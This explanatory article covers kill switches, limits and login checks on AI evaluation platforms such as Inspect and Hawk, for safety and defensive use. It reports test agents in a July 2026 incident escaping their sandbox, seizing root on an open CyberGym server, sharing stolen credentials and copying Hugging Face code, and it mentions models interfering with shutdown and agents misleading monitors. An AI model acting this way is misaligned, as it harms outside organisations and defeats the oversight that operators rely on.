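# Access control and kill switches for AI evaluation platforms

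## What an evaluation platform is and what it means to stop one

AI developers, government institutes and their contractors test models to find out what the models can do, including whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Much of this testing now involves agents, which are AI models connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, so that they can act over many steps without a person. An evaluation platform is the software and machines that run these tests, together with the screens and commands people use to start, watch and stop them. One test may consist of hundreds of runs, each of which is one agent's attempt at one task. The operators, who are responsible for the test, often switch off some of the model's usual safeguards and sometimes let the model reach the open internet, because they want to measure the most it can do.

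An operator who sees an agent do something unexpected needs to know which parts of the platform can be stopped, who may stop them and how quickly. This became urgent in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* and AISI's *Incident Report* describe these events.

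"Kill switch" is the popular name for a control outside the agent that stops one run, a group of runs or a whole system on command. Perez (2026) objects to the phrase in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, because it suggests that a single act is enough to stop a machine. Operators can intervene at several points in a platform, and stopping activity at one point can leave the others running.

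### The path of a task through a platform

Hawk, the platform of the evaluation group METR, has the usual parts, and METR's *Architecture* shows how a task moves through them. An operator writes a file naming the tasks, models and settings and submits it from a command line. A server checks the operator's login and the settings, then creates a job on a cluster of machines. A web console shows progress and results. Closing the console or the terminal window does not stop the run. Taking down the server prevents new submissions, but runs already on the cluster continue, and operators may lose the screen they would have used to stop them.

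The job scheduler holds runs in a queue and starts each one when there is room. Halting the scheduler keeps queued runs from starting but does not stop runs that have already started.

Once a run starts, a program called the harness passes the task to the model, carries out the model's tool calls and records the result. The harness is a good place to stop a run because a model by itself only produces output. In Perez's example, a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the email goes out only if a program with access to the account sends it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this separation in Inspect, the open-source evaluation software on which Hawk is built. The harness runs outside the sandbox, the container or virtual machine meant to confine what the agent can reach, and sends commands into it. The control must sit outside the agent because experiments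 in 2026 found some models interfering with a shutdown, as Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) and Financial Express reported.

Killing the harness stops further commands from going into the sandbox, but a program that an earlier command started may still be running there. A scheduler that treats the kill as a crash may also restart the harness.

The model usually runs on other machines, often another company's. By default, Hawk sends requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers through a proxy, a relay where METR can block them. Without the model, the agent cannot make new decisions, though instructions it has already issued may still take effect. The harness may also treat the refusal as a temporary fault. METR's *Eval Set Config Reference* warns that the software by default retries a failed request indefinitely, at growing intervals,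 so an evaluation can still show as running while the provider refuses every request. If access is restored, the agent can continue.

Deleting the sandbox ends the programs inside it and may destroy files that investigators will want. The stop does not always last, because Hawk automatically recreates a sandbox that crashes. Ending a run, in turn, does not always remove its resources. METR notes that they often stay on the cluster for about an hour after a run finishes or crashes, and that the automatic cleaner never removes them for some crashed jobs. On Dreadnode's platform, by contrast, the command that cancels an evaluation also terminates its active sandboxes.

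Traffic leaving the sandbox passes through a network gateway or an equivalent set of network rules. Closing the gateway cuts the agent off from the internet but lets it keep working inside the sandbox, provided the harness reaches the sandbox and the model by another route. AISI treats network isolation as separate from restricting the agent's tools and from preventing it from escaping to the host machine, so closing the gateway addresses only network isolation.

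Perez goes further down, to the processors and the power supply. Cutting the power stops the local machines, but it may corrupt the logs that would explain what happened, and it does not undo what the agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records. A credential (a password, key or token that proves identity to a system) also survives if the agent has copied it to an outside service. Anyone who finds the copy can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. Hawk's temporary download links are similar, since the storage service does not recheck the holder's permission while a link is valid.

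Containment means cutting off an agent's access and stopping its effects, both of which may continue after its run has ended. It can require outside help, as when AISI worked with GitHub, the code-hosting service, to remove what an agent had left there.

### Pausing, ending and cutting off

A pause holds the agent between steps and keeps its state so that the run can continue later. Hawk can do this while a tool call waits for human approval. METR's *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)* explains that the waiting run does not use the model, but its sandbox stays up and any time limit keeps counting. A pause therefore gives operators time to think and leaves the sandbox in place. However, background programs in the sandbox can keep running, and the run may end if the pause outlasts the time limit.

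Ending a run is final for that attempt, although some platforms can restart the work from a saved checkpoint. An operator can first let the harness finish its logs and score the partial work, or can kill everything at once and be left with a less complete record.

Neither command necessarily affects the queue. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, lets users launch batches of training runs called sweeps. According to its *Pause, resume, and cancel sweeps*, "pause" and "stop" both prevent new runs from starting but let active runs finish. Only "cancel" kills the active runs, and it does so too abruptly for them to run their own clean-up code. Stopping an individual run makes the software start the next one, and deleting a project does not stop its active sweeps. These choices are sensible for someone tuning a model, but an operator who pressed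 "stop" to halt a misbehaving agent could lose valuable minutes because the active runs would continue.

Cutting the network or revoking credentials limits what an agent can reach but doesn't end its run. Operators have to revoke every credential the agent holds, including any they never meant it to have, and revocation takes time to spread. With Unkey, a service that issues and checks access keys, a deleted key can take up to 60 seconds to stop working everywhere. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire by themselves, which limits the damage when nobody revokes them.

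Shutting off the model has a wider effect than the other kinds of stop. Blocking the model at the platform's own proxy can halt decisions in every run that uses it. If the provider shuts down the model's servers, customers who have nothing to do with the test also lose access.

### Automatic halts and human ones

A halt condition is a rule fixed in advance that ends or pauses a run, such as a time limit, a spending limit or a severe alert. It works at night and across hundreds of runs at once, but someone has to think of the condition and its scope beforehand. Hawk's cost limit, for example, applies separately to each sample (one attempt at a task), so a $10 limit would allow 200 samples to spend $2,000 in total. Time and cost are also poor measures of an agent's conduct, because an agent can do a good deal of harm in its first five minutes while spending little.

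Alerts from a monitor, the program or team that watches agents' activity, come closer to what operators care about. Perez cites an experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, with an average warning of 3.7 steps. Such warnings are relevant to a failure that Perez considers common in realistic settings, in which an agent takes one reasonable-looking step after another until it commits a violation. A person reading along might see no reason to stop the agent at any single step. People also grow inattentive when they supervise a process that rarely needs them.

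A human stop is still necessary for whatever the rules miss, but it can be slow and depends on someone watching. Rules and human stops can also work together. Hawk holds a selected tool call until an operator approves it, and if the operator has set a deadline, Hawk rejects the call when the deadline passes. Without a deadline, the call waits indefinitely unless another limit ends the attempt first. A platform that relies on human judgment therefore also needs a rule for what happens when no one responds.

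### Who may give the command

Authentication means checking who or what is sending a command, and authorization means checking whether that sender may give it. Hawk's users log in and receive a token that accompanies their later requests. METR's *Security* lists the server, the model proxy and the service that issues storage credentials among the components that check this token. A user who passes the check may still have limited permissions. METR's *CLI Reference* describes a read-only login that lets a user watch jobs and call models but not start or change jobs. Such a user could see a run going wrong but presumably could not stop it.

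An access check on a stop control can fail by letting a stranger stop the test, or by keeping out the person who ought to stop it. The first failure occurs when an endpoint, a network address at which a program accepts requests, carries out stop commands without requiring a login, or when the check is too easy to fool. Perez describes how a stranger used the display name of an agent's owner and began giving orders. Without checking anything else, the agent erased its files, handed over its administrator rights and switched itself off.

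Someone who should have access can be locked out for ordinary reasons, such as a login outage, an outdated permissions list, or the only colleague with permission being asleep. Hawk's live control channel, through which operators can cancel a run, refuses access when the permission record is missing or incomplete. This is the right way to keep strangers out, but it can also block a legitimate operator who urgently needs to cancel a run.

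The same tension exists with escalator stop buttons, which have no access check. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize the buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

A wrongful stop of an AI test wastes computing time and perhaps a day's results, or less if the platform can resume from checkpoints. A failed stop is usually more harmful because it may let an agent go on acting against outsiders. This is a reason to let more people stop a test than start one. But stop controls often come with other powers. Through Hawk's control channel, a person can cancel a run, but can also approve tool calls and, in some runs, send the agent messages. A weaker login check on the whole channel would therefore give a stranger much more than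 the ability to stop a run. A separate command that can only stop runs would avoid that problem.

### An invented example: 200 runs, stopped after 30 minutes

Suppose, for simplicity, that a test has 200 runs, that the platform executes 20 at a time, and that each takes exactly 20 minutes. After 30 minutes, runs 1 to 20 have finished, runs 21 to 40 are halfway through and 160 are waiting. The platform cleans up slowly, so the sandboxes of the finished runs still exist. The agent in run 27 has started a background program in its sandbox, copied an access key into a file and uploaded that file to an outside website. An operator notices the upload.

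The table shows the platform's state just after each command, assuming that the operator gives no other command and that neither the model nor the harness depends on the sandbox's internet connection.

| Command at minute 30 | Active runs | Queued runs | What else remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the web console | 20 | 160 | Everything |
| Pause the queue | 20, finishing by minute 40 | 160, on hold | Background program, key, file |
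| Pause the active runs | 20, on hold | 160 | Background program, key, file |
| End run 27 only | 20, as run 41 takes its place | 159 | Perhaps the background program; key, file |
| End all active runs | 20 new ones, runs 41 to 60 | 140 | Perhaps the background program; key, file |
| Cancel the queue | 20, finishing by minute 40 | 0 | Background program, key, file |
| Cancel the queue and end all active runs | 0 | 0 | Up to 40 sandboxes, perhaps the background program; key, file |
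| Cut the sandboxes' network access | 20, without internet | 160 | Background program, key, file |
| Revoke the copied key | 20 | 160 | Background program, file |
| Shut off the model | 20, stalled and retrying | 160 | Background program, key, file |

Ending all the active runs would not, on its own, reduce the number of agents at work, because a queued run would replace each one that ended. The operator would do better to cancel the queue first. Cutting the network next would stop further uploads from all 20 sandboxes while keeping their contents for investigators. The operator could then end the runs, save the logs and delete the sandboxes, including those left over from the first 20 runs. The operator should revoke the key without waiting for these steps, since anyone who reads the file can use the key. The file will stay up until the website's owner or somebody with access to the account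 removes it.

The order matters because agents work quickly. A revoked key might take a minute to stop working everywhere. If each agent makes six tool calls a minute, the 20 active runs will make 120 calls in that time.

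## Limits, stop commands and logins in Inspect, Vivaria and Hawk

Hawk passes several of its limits, including those on time and messages, directly to Inspect, according to METR's *Running Evaluations*. Inspect's rules for ending a run therefore apply on METR's platform too. Inspect calls a run a "sample", and it calls a batch of runs, such as a set of hacking challenges given to one model, a "task".

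### Limits on a single run

UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes six limits that an operator can place on each run: clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. They are mainly meant to end runs in which the agent is stuck, because it has no realistic chance of finishing or because a command in the sandbox never returns. Inspect doesn't treat reaching a limit as an error. It ends the run and scores whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as incorrect, so someone who reads only the scores can't tell an agent that ran out of time from one that tried and failed.

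Inspect checks the token and cost limits when the harness calls the model, the turn limit when the model's response comes back, and the message limit both before a call and when the conversation changes. If an agent starts a three-hour network scan and waits for the result, it uses no tokens and adds no messages during that time, so none of these four limits would end the run. A clock-time limit would, because Inspect can cancel a run while it is waiting. Operators can also set a time-out for each command. In UK AISI's example, a run may last 15 minutes and a single shell command three minutes.

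Working time excludes time a run spends waiting, for instance for a free model connection or a person's approval. This is fairer to agents on a busy platform. But Inspect does not count background programs in the sandbox as work, so a run can last much longer than its working limit. UK AISI advises operators to always set a clock-time limit as well, for example a 30-minute clock limit with a 10-minute working limit.

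A turn is one response from the model. It can add several messages to the conversation, because each tool call's result is also a message. If a conversation opens with two messages and the agent makes one tool call per turn, a limit of 30 messages allows 14 turns. A turn limit is a looser control on the agent's actions, since a model can request several tool calls in one turn. METR has seen one turn produce ten requests for approval. At that rate, a limit of 300 turns would allow 3,000 tool calls.

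For the cost limit, Inspect multiplies token counts by prices the operator supplies, and it reports an error if any model in the test has no price. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* describes the check as "cooperative", meaning any code that records a cost must itself trigger the comparison of the total with the limit. New code that omits this step could overspend without ending the run.

Whoever writes a test can also suspend some limits for part of the code, for example while a model writes an expensive summary. An agent's own code in the sandbox cannot suspend the working-time limit, so that limit depends on the people who write and review the test. Limits can also stop more than they should. UK AISI's *Changelog* lists two corrections in the version of 31 October 2026 for cases in which a limit on one agent or tool had ended the whole run.

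Inspect can also fail a whole batch when too many of its runs end in errors. This threshold helps catch a broken test, such as one whose sandboxes keep crashing, but it reveals little about an agent's conduct, because an agent can misbehave without causing an error. Runs that reach a limit do not count towards the threshold, and according to UK AISI's *Control Channel*, neither do runs that an operator records as cancelled. UK AISI's *Early Stopping* describes a further feature, which saves computing time by skipping runs when earlier scores have already settled the result.

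### Cancelling one run or a whole batch

Every Inspect evaluation opens a local control endpoint that lets an operator send commands from a second terminal. The endpoint is a Unix domain socket, which accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. It has no separate login because the operating system restricts access to the account that started the evaluation. A colleague therefore cannot use the stop commands without access to that account.

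An operator can turn the endpoint off for an ordinary evaluation, and the evaluation continues if the endpoint fails to open. Inspect requires the endpoint for evaluations that run in the background after the terminal closes, because nobody could watch or cancel them without it. It does not let an operator start a background evaluation with the endpoint turned off, and it terminates the evaluation if the endpoint fails to open.

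The command `inspect ctl sample cancel` ends one run. Inspect scores the partial work unless the operator asks it to record the run as an error or as cancelled. Another command cancels a single tool call, after which the model receives an ordinary time-out message and continues. This is useful when a program hangs, but it is a poor response to a harmful action because the agent can try again.

UK AISI provides gentler and harsher ways to stop a batch:

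| Command | Active runs | Waiting runs |
|---|---|---|
| `task pause` | Continue | Wait until the operator resumes the batch |
| `task pause --now` | Stop at their next model call until the operator resumes the batch | Wait until the operator resumes the batch |
| `task drain` | Finish and receive normal scores | Never start |
| `task cancel --action score` | End now, with a score for partial work | Never start |
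| `task cancel` | End now; the log keeps their transcripts | Never start |

In the earlier example, with 20 active runs and 160 waiting, a drain at minute 30 would let the misbehaving agent work until minute 40. `task pause --now` acts sooner and the operator can reverse it, but the hold begins only at the next model call, so a shell command already under way continues. A plain `task cancel` is the strongest of these commands and overrides a drain or a slower cancel that is still in progress.

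An Inspect evaluation may contain several batches. Inspect has a command to pause them all, but no command to cancel them all. To end everything, an operator can pause the evaluation with `--now` and then cancel each batch separately, or kill the Inspect process.

A tool that is waiting for a result usually stops as soon as the operator cancels it, but UK AISI warns that code in a separate thread may keep running. The operator then has to cancel the run and, if that fails too, kill the process.

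Inspect does not automatically retry a batch that an operator has cancelled, but an operator can requeue a cancelled run while the batch is still going. Relaunching a batch after a drain or a scored cancel also starts the runs that never began. Someone who stops a test for safety reasons should tell colleagues why, or one of them may restart it in good faith.

Operators can also attach to a single run and watch it live. According to UK AISI's *Agent Intervention*, Ctrl+N cancels the run and Ctrl+L cancels the current tool call, even if the agent cannot receive messages from an operator. Inspect logs interruptions and operators' messages, so later readers can see where a person intervened.

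### The log viewer

Inspect's log viewer displays results in a web browser. According to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*, it shows each run's messages, scoring decisions and other details. A menu links to every evaluation in the log directory. The messages from a hacking test may include working attack steps, passwords the agent found and answers to the test.

By default the viewer listens on port 7575 of 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. People often run tests on a remote server and want to read the logs on a laptop. For this, UK AISI's *inspect view* suggests the address 0.0.0.0, which makes the viewer accept connections through all the server's network addresses. The note on this setting mentions no password or token, so an operator who uses it should assume that anyone who can reach the port can read every log in the directory, and should put a firewall or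 a login page in front of the viewer.

An SSH tunnel is safer. It carries the viewer's traffic to the operator's own computer over an encrypted connection, so the viewer can stay on 127.0.0.1 while the server's normal SSH login keeps strangers out. On a shared server, other users may still be able to open the viewer, because 127.0.0.1 is usually available to every account on the machine. The control socket is better protected from those users. Stop commands go through that socket, so an open viewer mainly puts the records at risk, and access to the viewer alone would not let a stranger stop a test.

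### Logging in to Vivaria

METR built Vivaria, its older platform, to run agents in test environments and study what they did. METR's *How to configure Vivaria to authenticate users with Auth0* describes two ways to log in. In the simpler one, users provide two fixed values from Vivaria's configuration. This may be good enough for one person's computer, but a team that shares the values can't use them to tell which member sent a command.

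The other way uses Auth0, a commercial login service. Auth0 checks each user and issues a token signed with RS256, in which the issuer signs with a private key and the recipient checks the signature with a public one. Vivaria can therefore detect a forged or altered token without holding the key needed to make one. Tokens last 24 hours by default, and METR notes that administrators may want to extend this. With a longer lifetime, operators are less likely to have to log in again during an incident, but a stolen token stays usable for longer.

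METR names two permissions that administrators can add. One lets researchers run read-only database queries, and the other, called `machine`, identifies automated users such as GitHub's build servers. Neither permission determines who may stop a run.

The `machine` permission also affects which token Vivaria gives an agent. When a person starts a run, Vivaria passes that person's token to the agent. If the user is automated, Vivaria instead obtains a weaker token from a second Auth0 application. The automated user's own token would let the agent create runs and start test environments, which Vivaria does not allow agents to do. An agent with that token could start new runs while an operator was ending the old ones.

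Vivaria also requires an administrator to list a model in a specific setting before the model can start working without human supervision on tasks with full internet access, according to METR's *How to run an agent on a task*.

### Who may stop a job on Hawk

METR documents stopping in much more detail for Hawk. `hawk stop` interrupts a job's active runs, scores their partial work and saves the results. `hawk delete` kills the job immediately without scoring and removes its resources from Kubernetes, the software that manages the cluster of machines, so it is quicker in an emergency.

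Some settings change what `hawk stop` does. With the `--error` option, it marks the interrupted runs as errors, and Hawk retries them if the job's configuration allows retries. A misbehaving agent stopped this way could therefore start running again. An operator can also configure a job to stay on the cluster after it finishes. If such a job uses Hawk's restricted credentials, only `hawk delete` removes it.

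Both commands keep the logs that Hawk has saved. METR notes that deleting a job also leaves its checkpoints in storage, so someone with permission can resume it later. A third command, `hawk purge`, permanently erases a job's logs, transcripts and database records. METR leaves it off by default and allows it only after the job's machines are gone. It is the wrong command during an incident because investigators will need the logs. A purge does not erase the prompts and responses that the model proxy has recorded.

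Hawk shows users the jobs whose models and code their groups cover, but seeing a job doesn't give them the right to stop it. Only the person who created a job can stop or delete it, according to METR's *Web Viewer*, which describes a Stop button with a Force stop behind it. Hawk administrators can also stop other people's jobs, but METR leaves the administrator role off by default. If nobody has turned it on and a job's creator is asleep, no colleague can end the whole job with the normal command.

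If the job has the live control channel, anyone with write access to all of the job's model groups can cancel individual runs through it, even if they don't own the job. But by default Hawk allows 120 sandboxes at once for each model under test, so cancelling runs one by one would be slow, and waiting runs could start in their place. Someone with direct control of the cluster could instead delete the job there, which is a common last resort on such systems.

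While an operator is connected, the channel opens a port on the operator's computer, and the port requires no login. METR warns that any program on the computer can use it to reach the job as that operator.

Hawk gives the program that runs a job the access token of the person who launched it, unless the job uses restricted credentials. If that person is an administrator, the test's code can use the administrator's powers, including resuming other people's jobs and making destructive edits to results. METR recommends that administrators use separate accounts for daily work and administration, or hold administrator rights only for short periods.

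### One stop request, step by step

Suppose an operator notices one of their own jobs misbehaving on Hawk and runs `hawk delete` with the job's ID. METR documents most of what follows, and the rest is general practice for such systems.

1. The operator has usually logged in earlier. METR documents that `hawk login` opens a browser and sends the user to an identity provider, a service such as Okta that checks who people are. The provider returns a one-time code, which Hawk exchanges for a token. Hawk requires a safeguard called PKCE, under which a stolen code is useless without a secret held by the program that began the login. Asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, is general practice.

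2. The token identifies the user, the issuer, the service it is for and the user's groups. METR documents these fields. The provider signs the token, so a user cannot add a group to it without invalidating the signature.

3. The command sends the job's ID and the token to Hawk's server, over an encrypted connection as a matter of general practice. If the operator gives no ID, Hawk uses the last job that the computer dealt with, and even reading a job's logs changes which job that is. METR documents a precaution against deleting the wrong one: `hawk delete` shows the target and asks for confirmation, and a script that skips this question must spell out the ID.

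4. The server checks the token, a step that METR documents only in outline. General practice is to verify the signature with the provider's public key and to reject a token that has expired or was issued for another service. METR spells out such checks for a different token, used by software that creates user accounts. For that one, Hawk checks the signature, the intended recipient and the sender, and allows a lifetime of at most five minutes.

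5. The server checks permission. METR documents that the user must be the job's creator or an administrator. Hawk ignores any claim to administrator status in the part of the token that lists what the user's program asked for, because a provider might grant those requests to anyone.

6. Kubernetes receives the order to remove the job. METR documents the result, which is that the job dies at once. In general, Kubernetes first asks a program to exit and kills it if it is still running after a grace period, by default 30 seconds.

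7. The sandboxes go too. METR documents this for `hawk delete`. After `hawk stop`, the program running the job scores the work and exits, and some resources may stay on the cluster for a while.

8. The server records the request. METR documents that Hawk logs the user, the action and the job, and that it adds a warning when an administrator stops someone else's job. These logs last 14 days by default, so an organisation that expects to investigate incidents should keep them longer.

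METR points out that its records of approval decisions identify an account but don't prove that a person, rather than software, was using it. The same is presumably true of records of stop commands.

A server can generally check a signed token without contacting the identity provider, so an operator who has already logged in may be able to stop a job during a short login outage. However, a token may also keep working until it expires, even after an employer has closed the holder's account. METR asks for tokens that last at least 30 minutes on Hawk, so access can continue for 30 minutes or more after the account is closed.

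Here too, a copied credential can keep working after the job ends. Hawk can give the program running a job temporary access to private code on GitHub, using tokens that each work for an hour. Revoking an agent's own credentials is a separate task, for which Okta and the software company MuleSoft offer tools.

### Harmful actions within the limits

Token and time limits do not detect harmful actions, so an agent can send a stolen password to an outside website and still solve the assigned task and receive full marks. Tighter limits would leave less time for harm, but they would also cut off honest attempts at difficult tasks, which are often the ones testers most want to measure.

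Inspect lets test developers add custom limits. Their code can end a run when it detects a chosen event, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden address, and Inspect handles this like any other limit. The hard part is writing code that detects the right events.

Automatic command filters have proved unreliable. METR describes a filter that allowed shell commands if they used approved program names. It let through commands that wrote a file and then executed it, and a stricter filter on the characters in a command did not solve the problem. METR recommends using a person or a model-based monitor wherever the safety decision matters. Rejecting a tool call blocks only that call, and the agent may then try something else, so Hawk also lets the approver end the run.

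If METR's monitor cannot assess a call, for instance because its model is unavailable, it passes the call to the next approver. If that approver is a human, the call waits for review. But some operators only want a record of the monitor's alerts, so they place an automatic "approve" after it, and the unassessed call goes ahead.

Real-time monitoring, which UK AISI added after its July 2026 incident, also requires deciding how much of an agent's output a monitor should read. An agent's text can contain instructions designed to manipulate an AI monitor. By default, Inspect's control commands therefore show a monitor which tools the agent used and for how long, but leave out what the agent wrote. The monitor can then see that the agent used the shell, but not whether it listed some files or attacked a website. If the operator gives the monitor the full text, it can recognise the attack, but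 the agent can try to mislead it. UK AISI advises operators to confine such a monitor and limit what it can do. If the monitor could only cancel runs, an agent that fooled it could do little damage through it, but might still persuade it not to raise an alert.

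## CyberGym: a public test server that required no login

METR and UK AISI wrote their platforms for colleagues who already have accounts, but a benchmark's test server may have to accept work from strangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped test agents used one such server as a base outside the company's network. The server was named after CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can reproduce known security flaws in real software.

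Wang, Shi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley created the benchmark, described in *CyberGym*, from 1,507 past flaws in 188 large software projects. In a typical task, the agent receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to produce an input file that triggers the flaw. The installation guide, sunblaze-ucb's *CyberGym* (sunblaze-ucb is the researchers' GitHub account), describes a script that sends the file to a submission server. The server runs the target program on the file and returns the program's output, which the agent can use to improve its next attempt.

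### The server on Modal

Modal is a cloud company that rents out computing power, including sandboxes for running untrusted code. One of its customers set up an application that, according to Modal, would compile and run code submitted by anyone on the internet. The Berkeley guide describes only sending input files to existing programs. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found an unknown third party had labelled the application "CyberGym" and given it an endpoint that the original software lacks. Presumably that endpoint compiled the code.

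The agents, which had left OpenAI's sandbox through a flaw in a package server, found the application on 9 July. According to OpenAI, they first ran code there at 08:30 UTC. By 11:34 they had root access (full control inside the customer's container), but could run only one command per submission. By 20:16 two agents had an interactive connection that let them run commands in the container directly.

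According to Dubach, the first root-level command that Hugging Face recovered dates from 04:01, more than seven hours before the first root access that OpenAI confirmed. Hugging Face's earlier start time is probably more accurate, because the company worked from logs it had retrieved from the container itself.

The container was useful to the agents mainly because it could reach the rest of the internet. OpenAI found that the agents used it to query other companies' services with exposed credentials, forward traffic through temporary tunnels and pass results to other runs. On 12 July they used it to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a Hugging Face user's account. Late that evening they connected it to Hugging Face's private company network and copied source code through that connection.

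OpenAI could not have dealt with all of this by ending its own runs, because programs the agents had left in the container could have kept running on a stranger's account. Hugging Face got the container shut down with the provider's cooperation, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). Logs retrieved from the container helped Hugging Face reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

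### Conflicting accounts of the login

Modal says that its platform and isolation held, that no other customer's work was affected, and that the customer's endpoint was open to the public without authentication. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, gave reporters the same account on 28 July. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, he added that the agents exploited a vulnerability in the customer's code. The missing login let the agents submit code, and the vulnerability presumably let them do more with the container than the customer had intended.

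OpenAI first described the breach differently. In an update published the same day, it wrote that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services. According to *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026), the agents used one account to relay outgoing traffic and another to store data, and only looked at the other two. OpenAI did not say whether the relay was the Modal customer's application, and it referred Nolan's questions about Modal back to the update. If it was, the companies disagreed about how the agents got in, since OpenAI said they used exposed credentials and Modal said the application required no login.

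According to both Modal and OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the endpoint required no authentication. But the report's timeline also states that someone shared a CyberGym API key (a credential that a program sends with its requests) on the agents' improvised message board at 03:32 UTC on 9 July, along with instructions for exploiting the Modal application. The first root command that Hugging Face recovered came 29 minutes later.

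The Berkeley guide suggests how both statements could be true. Its example submission includes no login, but the operator later uses an API key to check the agent's submissions. The public guide includes a working example of that key. If the Modal customer kept that key, the agents could have had access to one part of the application with it, while the part that ran code required no key. This is a guess, since OpenAI does not say what the key opened or where it came from. If it is right, replacing the key would have been sensible but would not have closed the endpoint that the agents used.

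Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July and revised it three days later to correct its account of who was responsible. The revised summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), attributes the server to "a user of a third-party infrastructure provider". It also makes clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the newer Berkeley benchmark that OpenAI was running, had no part in operating OpenAI's test.

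Jingxuan He, a co-author of CyberGym, told Bloomberg that many copies of the benchmark exist and that he did not know who had set up this one, as The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026) reports. He said that whoever set it up had clearly not secured it properly, because anyone on the internet could reach it, and he called for more secure evaluation software. The Berkeley researchers had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built a way to detect them, but the cheating they had seen before stayed within the sandbox and the code repositories provided.

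### Why a benchmark server might be left open

It is unknown why the customer left out a login, but there are ordinary reasons to do so. An agent may submit dozens of attempts at one task, each from a new sandbox. Without a login, the operator doesn't have to put a credential in every sandbox, and a test doesn't fail halfway through because a token has expired.

Open access also helps other researchers reproduce a result. The full set of CyberGym's target programs takes up about 10 terabytes, and the reduced version takes about 130 gigabytes, plus 240 gigabytes of benchmark data. Few people will download that much to check a single score. A shared server lets researchers test against the same programs without storing the files.

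The installation guide also makes it easy to create an open server by accident. Its example command starts the submission server on 0.0.0.0, the same setting that opens Inspect's log viewer to other machines. This makes sense on a private network, where sandboxes on other machines have to reach the server, but on a machine with a public address and no firewall, it lets anyone connect. Modal, though, says it never accepts unauthenticated traffic by default, so allowing it there takes a deliberate choice.

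Other organisers let outsiders take part but require a login. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, gives every team in its security competition a private token, which the team must send with each request to the server. CSIRT-MU's *Challenge submission* describes a contest for security agents in which registered participants receive a key for submitting their results. Registration takes participants little effort and lets the organiser shut out one of them without closing the contest.

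An operator who does not need outside participants can avoid this problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *CyberGym* describes a version of the benchmark in which the target programs sit on a separate private network and the agent can reach only a program that forwards its submissions.

### What Modal's four safeguards would have changed

Modal recommends that customers who expose anything to the public internet require authentication, accept connections only from listed addresses, restrict outgoing traffic and treat all submitted code as untrusted.

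A login would have kept out an agent that just came across the address, but it might not have kept these agents out for long, because they were good at finding credentials. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Personal tokens that expire quickly would have been a stronger barrier than a single password for all users or a key printed in a public guide. The server's owner could also have seen whose token the agents were using and revoked it.

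An address allowlist makes a server accept connections only from listed network addresses. The agents' requests went through OpenAI's package server or public relay services, so a list of a few university machines would probably have blocked them. But an allowlist can't distinguish between users who share an address. If OpenAI's researchers had been legitimate users of the server, their company's address might have been on the list, and the agents could have connected from it.

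Restricting outgoing traffic would have limited the harm to outsiders most directly. A server that tests submissions has to receive them and return results, but it rarely needs to contact any other machine. With outgoing connections blocked, the agents could still have run code in the container and read the replies, but they could not have used it as a relay or joined it to Hugging Face's network. The block might not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents had other routes. On the evening of 12 July, one of them downloaded the same 731 MB file through OpenAI's package server.

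A Modal sandbox already isolated the submitted code, which did not reach other customers' work. Such a sandbox protects the host and its other customers, but it does little for third parties if the code inside can connect to them. The customer could also have checked submissions for hidden commands, run them without root access, and given each one a new container with a short time limit. These steps would have made it harder to turn a grading program into a lasting base, but strangers could still have used the computer, because the application was designed to run their code.

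### The MCP Inspector flaw and consoles on local addresses

The Modal application was exposed through its public address. A flaw in MCP Inspector, which became public in June 2025, is a reason to protect even test consoles that accept connections only from the developer's own computer.

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. Developers use MCP Inspector to test and debug the servers that provide those tools. The Inspector consists of a client, which the developer operates, and a proxy, which passes on the client's instructions and can start programs on the computer. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-49596*, versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the two, so the proxy would carry out commands without checking that they came from the client.

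*CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in OSV's database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, which is critical. According to the rating, an attacker can exploit it over a network with a simple attack and no existing access. The victim only has to do something ordinary, such as opening a web page. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, and NVD advises users to upgrade to it or a later version.

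A local address is not enough protection because the developer's web browser also runs on the local machine. If a developer has a test console running and visits an unrelated website that an attacker controls, a script on that site can make the browser send a request to the console. The console receives it as a request from its own computer. Browsers usually prevent the script from reading the reply, but the attacker may not need the reply if the request is a command to start a program or delete a test.

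A session token helps because the attacker's page doesn't have it. The console creates a long random value when it starts, gives it to its own page and rejects any request without it. The console can also refuse requests from other sites. For many requests, browsers attach the address of the site whose script made them, and the script cannot change that address.

The token and the origin check are both worth having. Another program on the same computer can forge the label, so the origin check won't stop it, but it still needs the token. If the token leaks, perhaps through a copied link or a log file, the origin check still blocks other websites from using it in the developer's browser.

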